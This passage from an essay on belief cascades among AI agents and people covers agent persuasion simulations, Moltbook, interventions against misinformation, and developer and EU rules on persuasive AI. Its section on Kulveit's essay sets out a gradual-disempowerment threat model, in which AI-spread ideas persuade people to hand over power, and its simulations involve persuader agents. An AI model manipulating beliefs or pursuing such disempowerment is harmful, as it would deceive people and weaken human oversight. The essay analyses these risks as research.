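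In the runs with a rival, messages sent directly by a persuader were associated with a total shift of between about a sixth and a third of the belief scale. When ordinary agents passed on the rival's case, the total shift was only 1.5% to 5% of the scale, and relays of the other side's case had a clear effect in just two of the four models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed message from the rival was associated with as large a shift as a direct one, but agents saw far fewer relayed messages. Most of the persuasion therefore came from broadcasting, despite the paper's title. These figures are correlations, however, and in the runs with a single persuader neither kind of message predicted which agents would change, so it is unclear what changed their beliefs.

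### What a chain of AI systems does to a message

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) played the telephone game with one AI model, Gemini 3 Flash. Each of a hundred relays received a text from the previous one, with an instruction to share the important parts with the next. About nine of the 26 details in a 195-word news story about library repairs survived, and nearly all the loss came in the first twenty relays. The town's name always survived. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt were among the first details to disappear.

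A second study started with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely hesitant to absolutely certain. All ten moved towards the same moderate confidence, and the gap between them shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. This is a good example of what Sperber calls an attractor, because independent chains arrived at much the same text from very different starting points. Emotional language also became milder.

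Such a chain would therefore tone down a hysterical rumour but make a tentative one sound more certain than it should. "The water might be contaminated, according to one resident" could easily become a statement that the water is contaminated. Human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them. Some of the loss occurred because the instruction to share the important parts was effectively a request for a summary. An AI system that forwarded whole documents would do less damage.

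### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos against humanity and invent a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Journalists found that anyone could post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to separate human-directed agents from independent ones. The agents' software normally wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent that posts regularly is probably acting on its own, while irregular posting suggests that somebody keeps intervening. Among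 the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% looked autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Li then traced six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. One theme, the habit of writing about "my human", came from the site's own instructions to agents. About 91% of the material on these themes was in new posts rather than replies, which again suggests broadcasting. A post's character faded quickly in conversation. By Li's measure, 30% of it was left after one step down a chain of replies if the post was human-influenced, and 38% if it was autonomous.

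The timing test is rough, since an agent can post irregularly just because its owner turns the computer off at night. Li's main check on it was a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular agents came back first. But Li says in one place that regular agents needed their owners to log them in again after the shutdown, and in another that they didn't. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that people were involved in the most famous posts.

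Two later analyses looked for contagion in the site's ordinary traffic. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied nearly 2.9 million posts and found that negative ones drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. But most replies to negative messages were neutral. About 30% were negative, compared with 20% of all comments, so a little of the negativity carried over. They found little evidence that it spread from one day to the next.

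*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) classified 1% of posts as political propaganda and found that 50 agents had written about half of it. Its figures allow a rough estimate of how well the propaganda spread. Propaganda posts that got any comments had about eight each, and 6.6% of those comments were also propaganda, or about one propaganda comment for every two posts. For ordinary posts, it was about one for every seven. If contagion explained the whole difference, each propaganda post with comments would have led to about 0.4 further pieces of propaganda. This estimate leaves out posts that agents later wrote elsewhere on the site, and some of the comments may have argued against the post. But 69% of all Moltbook posts got no comments, so the average across all propaganda posts could well be lower.

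### From simulated agents to people

So far, AI agents are poor substitutes for people in experiments on how false beliefs spread. Good substitutes would be useful because nobody can ethically plant hundreds of false beliefs in a real town. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* didn't check its results against human data. Its agents drifted back to one default opinion when two sides argued, which is natural for copies of the same model but not for people with different histories. Copies also share blind spots, so a claim that misleads one may mislead the others.

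Simulated agents also skip some of the steps where human cascades fail. Yu's agents automatically published an article whenever they accepted a claim, whereas the people in Costello's experiments often came to believe a conspiracy theory but still didn't want to post about it. Agents in these simulations don't get bored or worry about looking foolish, and they read what the researchers give them.

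People and Gemini changed texts differently when retelling them, though the comparison is rough. News stories became more opinionated and more negative as people passed them on, while Gemini's relays made texts calmer. I would use simulations like these to find mechanisms worth testing on people, but not to estimate R for a human population. They are better evidence about AI agents themselves, and that evidence matters more as people let agents search and shop for them.

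### Ideas that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit thinks the spread of ideas among AI systems could eventually threaten human survival. The argument in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* has four premises:

1. Ideas evolve, as Dawkins argued.
2. Until now every idea has depended on human brains, so an idea that destroyed the people who held it would destroy itself. No cake recipe kills the cook.
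3. A germ that lives mainly in one species faces no such limit on how much harm it does to another species that it only occasionally infects.
4. AI systems can now copy and change ideas too.

Kulveit concludes that if a culture came to spread mainly between AI systems, human welfare would have little effect on which of its ideas survived, so those ideas could be arbitrarily bad for people. Kulveit doesn't expect many repeats of the Xhosa cattle-killing, and thinks we are more likely to see ideas that persuade people to pour resources into spreading them through AI.

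This is the cultural part of a wider worry called *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over more of the work, without a sudden seizure of power. Kulveit considers culture the hardest part to notice because people's beliefs are part of who they are. They might come to think that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and willingly hand over their wealth. Votes and property wouldn't protect them, because people use both to get what they want, and their wants would have changed.

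Such ideas could be arbitrarily bad, but that doesn't mean they would be, because losing the limit allows harmful ideas to survive without favouring them over harmless ones. One commenter on the essay pointed out that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa brains to spread either. If ideas tended to harm any group they didn't need, world culture should have evolved to be as incompatible as possible with Xhosa survival, yet the Xhosa have survived. Another commenter concluded that ideas which don't depend on a group will have no particular tendency to harm it.

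Humans have driven many species to extinction without wishing them harm, by using the land they lived on. Ideas among AI systems could threaten people in the same way only if the systems holding them controlled things people can't do without, such as energy or farmland. The danger therefore depends at least as much on how much power people give AI as on how ideas evolve.

Another objection is that social media algorithms already promote ideas regardless of whether believers thrive, and the results, however bad, haven't threatened human survival. This comparison is limited because people still write and read most of those posts, so ideas on social media still depend on people. But so do ideas in AI systems today. Moltbook's conversations were shallow and people started its best-known themes, while the spiral personas faded after the model that produced most of them became unavailable. Companies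 also choose what their models learn and when to switch them off. Ideas can spread through AI systems, but a culture that spreads mainly between them doesn't yet exist.

Kulveit thinks the more likely danger is ideas that lead people to help spread them through AI, and this has at least a small precedent. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it within days because users who had grown attached to it campaigned for its return. Most of these users had probably never heard of spirals, but their campaign also brought back the model on which spiral personas mainly appeared.

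Some commenters expect trustworthy AI advisers to protect people from manipulative ideas, and doubt that anything short of superhuman persuasion could overcome their advice. Kulveit replies that the philosopher William MacAskill isn't superhumanly persuasive, yet helped convince many people to devote money and careers to unselfish goals. That is a fair answer to the claim that only superhuman persuasion could move so many people, but it doesn't show that good advice would fail. People can also avoid an idea after seeing it harm others who adopt it. This works best when the harm comes quickly, as it did for the Xhosa. It would offer much less protection against a belief such as AI succession, which might not harm its followers for decades.

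## Ways to slow harmful spread and what they achieve

Reducing exposure, adoption or retransmission slows an idea's spread, and the same percentage cut to any of the three lowers R equally. In the water rumour, R drops from 0.5 to 0.45 whether believers tell 10% fewer people or convince 10% fewer of those they tell. Researchers have mostly tested these measures on false claims. Corrections can't help when a dangerous idea is true, so the only options are to limit who sees it and who passes it on.

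### Limiting exposure

The most direct measure is to delete the message. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated this with a model fitted to 454 bursts of misleading stories on Twitter during the 2020 American election. In the simulation, deleting every post about a story 30 minutes after it began spreading rapidly cut total posts by 94%, while waiting four hours cut them by 56%. No platform could find and judge every false story in half an hour, and one that caught only a fifth of them in that time would cut total posts by about 19%.

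In the simulation, banning verified accounts after their third misleading story cut posts by only 13% (uncertainty range 2% to 23%), even though a small number of people share most of the links to fake-news sites. Rules based on audience size had large effects only when they covered accounts with as few as about 10,000 followers, which would mean banning tens of thousands of people.

A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues modeled a "circuit breaker" that does this to fast-spreading stories, and found that a 10% cut in "virality" after four hours reduced posts by 45%, nearly as much as deletion. The 10% cut is a bigger intervention than it sounds, because the number of posts in the model rises exponentially with the virality score. If the score is multiplying posts by 100, a 10% cut lowers that to 100^0.9, or about 63, and the model repeats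 the cut every five minutes.

Changing what people see may also come too late if they have already chosen whom to follow, as happened in the experiment on X's feed. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, tried to change such choices directly with advertisements. These urged 28,582 X users who followed sources of health misinformation to follow a health institution or a reliable influencer. One version drew more clicks than the others, but the advertisements didn't change whom people followed.

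*Friction* makes sharing slightly slower. Twitter began asking users who were about to retweet an unopened article whether they wanted to read it first. According to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), Twitter reported that people then opened articles 40% more often. The prompt lowers R only if some people decide not to share an article after reading it, and the 40% figure doesn't measure that.

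### Inoculation

*Inoculation*, a form of "prebunking", warns people about a manipulative technique before they meet it and shows them a weak example. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language, using jokes and cartoon clips as examples (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques in invented posts. The videos had less effect on what people said they would share, and for two of the five the difference could have been due to chance.

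The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours, they asked some viewers which technique a headline used, and compared the answers with those of similar users who hadn't seen a video. Across 22,632 answers, the improvement was equivalent to a rise from 50% correct to about 54.5%. This was just below the minimum effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter, although one of the two videos reached it. The researchers had also told people to look for a technique, whereas someone scrolling through a feed has to think of doing so.

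In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) placed the video on emotional language partway through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts when the whole feed consisted of posts invented to test that one technique, but made no difference to sharing when the feed contained real tweets, or invented posts that used other techniques as well. But in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) found that inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation on a simulated platform, and did so more than labels marking posts as false.

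Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, aimed video advertisements at 967,640 accounts on X and found no meaningful change in what people posted. The test settled little because only about 7.5% of the targeted accounts saw a video. Even if the videos had cut harmful posts by a fifth among those people, the average for the whole group would have fallen by just 1.5%.

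Any protection also fades. The same paper cites evidence that the effect of this video decays within 48 hours. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes a 15-minute game whose benefits wore off within two months unless researchers kept testing the players. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that reminders make the protection last longer. Few researchers check how long it lasts, and 35 of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* measured the effect only immediately afterwards.

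Inoculation might also teach people to distrust everything. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that an inoculation game made players more likely to call any post false, but little or no better at telling true posts from false ones. Inoculation can avoid this problem. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false claims against climate action and hardly changed how they judged true statements.

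### Corrections and AI debunking

Corrections reach people after they have come across a claim. They usually help a little, but *Just the Facts* (November 2026) notes that the effect often shrinks or disappears among committed believers. AI dialogues work better, and the paper describes two experiments that tested why, with 2,193 Americans who believed in conspiracy theories.

In the standard version, an AI model answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, and average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. They warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them, presented the conversation as a debate, or told the AI to inform rather than persuade, and none of these changes made a clear difference. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points,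 although the AI still said the theory was false. Facts and reasoning therefore seem to account for most of the drop. Trust or style could still contribute, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points.

In the second experiment, a single written message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. A message is easier to deliver, and people can forward it, though it may be less convincing to a friend who believes the theory for other reasons.

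Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Of those who leaned towards it at the start, the standard conversation moved 17% to the other side of the scale in the first experiment and 23% in the second. Participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas debunkers elsewhere first have to get believers' attention, as political campaigns do.

### Discouraging people from passing things on

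Some people share a false post because they never stop to ask whether it is true. An *accuracy prompt* reminds them to consider it. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (2022), Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their own experiments and found that prompts lowered people's intention to share false headlines by 10%. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated one of the experiments and found no effect in the first 701 participants and a small effect after adding 882 more. *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, 2022) found a reduction of 4.9%.

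Effects on real sharing are smaller still, and they seem to last only while people keep seeing prompts. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports an experiment on 33 million Facebook users. In the hour after the first prompt, people who had recently shared misinformation were 2.6% less likely to share any. Over three weeks, about three prompts per person had no detectable effect. On Twitter, about three prompts a day for more than a week reduced the chance of sharing low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3% among active users who had shared it before.

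X also attaches notes to misleading posts. Volunteers write and rate these Community Notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received notes in 2023 with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Once a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer further reposts. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6%, because about three-quarters of the reposts came before the note.

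Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* that the median note appeared 18 hours after the post, but posts got half their reposts within about six hours. In Slaughter's data, notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 25%. Notes that took more than 47 hours cut total reposts by 0.1% and seemed to draw extra views to old posts.

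Notes also shortened chains of reposts by more than would be expected from the drop in the number of reposts. People who saw a post through someone else's repost seem to have been more put off by the note than the original poster's followers were. Notes therefore slow contagion more than they slow broadcasts.

Chuai and colleagues found that X displayed only 10% of Community Notes, and *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 88% of notes on health posts never got enough ratings for a verdict. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work for the company that runs X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that AI writers have helped raise the number of displayed notes by 86%.

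Writing notes faster doesn't remove the wait for raters to approve them. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), approved AI notes took a median of 7.4 hours to win approval, compared with 5.9 for human ones. Faster writing also doesn't make political opponents agree on a note. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a media watchdog, checked 189 posts containing false claims about the midterm elections and found notes on only 13. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no measurable improvement in what users post after a note corrects them.

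### Why small cuts can add up

Most of these effects are small, but each seed leads to 1/(1 − R) adopters on average, so a small cut in R can greatly reduce the total when R is just below 1.

| R | Adopters per seed | After a 10% cut in R | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.78 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 | 91% |

When R is just above the threshold of 1, a 10% cut can stop a self-sustaining cascade by lowering R from 1.05 to about 0.95. The same cut achieves little when R is far above 1. In the SIR model, lowering R from 3 to 2.7 reduces the share of people the idea reaches from 94% to 92%.

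Bak-Coleman and colleagues found the same kind of amplification. In their simulation, cutting everyone's sharing by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% reduced total posts by 15%, 26%, 40% and 56%. The simple formula with an R of 0.78 gives almost the same reductions of 15%, 26%, 41% and 59%.

They then combined several modest measures. They reduced everyone's sharing by 10%, applied the circuit breaker to 5% of stories after two hours, and deleted a fifth of those stories after four hours. They also kept existing bans and applied the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. Together these measures cut total posts by 53%. To get the same result from reduced sharing alone, people would have to share nearly 40% less, a far larger drop than prompts have achieved.

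The effects of measures that act on different steps multiply. Three separate 10% cuts lower an R of 0.9 to 0.66 and reduce the total adopters per seed from 10 to 2.9. The first cut accounts for most of that drop, bringing the total to 5.3 on its own. Returns also diminish in the simulation, where a package roughly twice as aggressive raises the reduction only from 53% to 63%.

The estimated effect of the modest package may still be too high. It is based on prompts reducing sharing by 10%, as in the survey experiments, but the Facebook experiment found a reduction of 2.6%, and only for an hour. With an R of 0.78, even a permanent 2.6% cut would lower the total by about 8% instead of 26%. For ordinary Twitter links, with an R of about 0.23, a full 10% cut would lower it by only 3%. The simulation also covers a single platform, and nobody has tested the package on real users.

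### Rules for AI developers

Developers can act earlier by limiting what a persuasive AI model can do. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set out how the company would test its models for severe risks. Persuasion was one of the four risk categories it tracked, and the framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored "high" in any of them after safeguards.

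In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework and dropped persuasion from the list. It said it would address persuasion through its guidelines for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can restrict what users do, but a high score on a persuasion test no longer blocks a release under the framework.

The revised framework tracks only risks of severe harm that are, among other things, either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion that stops when its source does fits that description poorly, much worse than a self-sustaining cascade would.

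Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Whether a model has reached it is hard to test, because there is no agreed way to convert an experimental result, such as a chatbot moving opinions on a tax policy by nine points, into an amount of harm.

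The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers harmful manipulation. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risks of manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI signed, so it has to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act it is based on is law and separately bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm.

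A different code, the EU's code on disinformation, covers platforms. It became part of the EU's Digital Services Act in July 2025, and platforms that sign it must undergo yearly audits (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

All these rules work best on companies that control access to their models. They would do little to stop a propagandist who downloads a model and trains it to persuade. Researchers have already done this with a model small enough to run on a laptop.

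### Slowing the truth by mistake

Efforts to slow false ideas will sometimes slow true or unsettled ones too. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped because investigators were still examining where the virus came from. Some governments suppress the truth on purpose, and Fair Observer's *Real-Time Verification Is the Only Way to Stop Viral Lies* points out that they cite misinformation to justify silencing critics and shutting down the internet.

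Under the same formula, a small cut made by mistake can do a lot of harm. If a true warning has an R of 0.9, mistakenly cutting R by 10% nearly halves the number of people who come to believe it. The same cut could stop the growth of a dissenting view that is slowly gaining ground.

When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended professional fact-checking in the United States, he said it had led to "too much censorship." Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, replies that fact-checkers have consistently asked for context and labels rather than removal. A label leaves readers free to disagree, but Meta could also show posts to fewer people after fact-checkers rated them false, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*.

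Accuracy prompts, friction and inoculation don't require anyone to judge individual claims. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, says that measures aimed at individuals have fewer implications for free expression than changes to whole platforms. On Facebook, accuracy prompts didn't detectably reduce the sharing of posts that weren't misinformation. But all three measures are among the weakest. Deleting or demoting a story does much more if it happens within hours, when the least is known about whether the story is true.

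Community Notes protect dissent by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree before a note is shown. Mündges objects that this lets partisans "hold facts hostage". The Decoder cites research in which raters acting in bad faith could suppress notes of their choice if they made up 5% to 20% of all raters. AI makes it easier to run that many fake accounts.

A general limit on persuasive AI would also cover the chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. Limiting only harmful manipulation would avoid this, but a company or regulator would have to decide which changes of mind are harmful. Rules against particular methods, such as inventing evidence or posing as a human, need less of that judgement. They would leave an honest dissenter free to use a chatbot, although a truthful chatbot can still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention.
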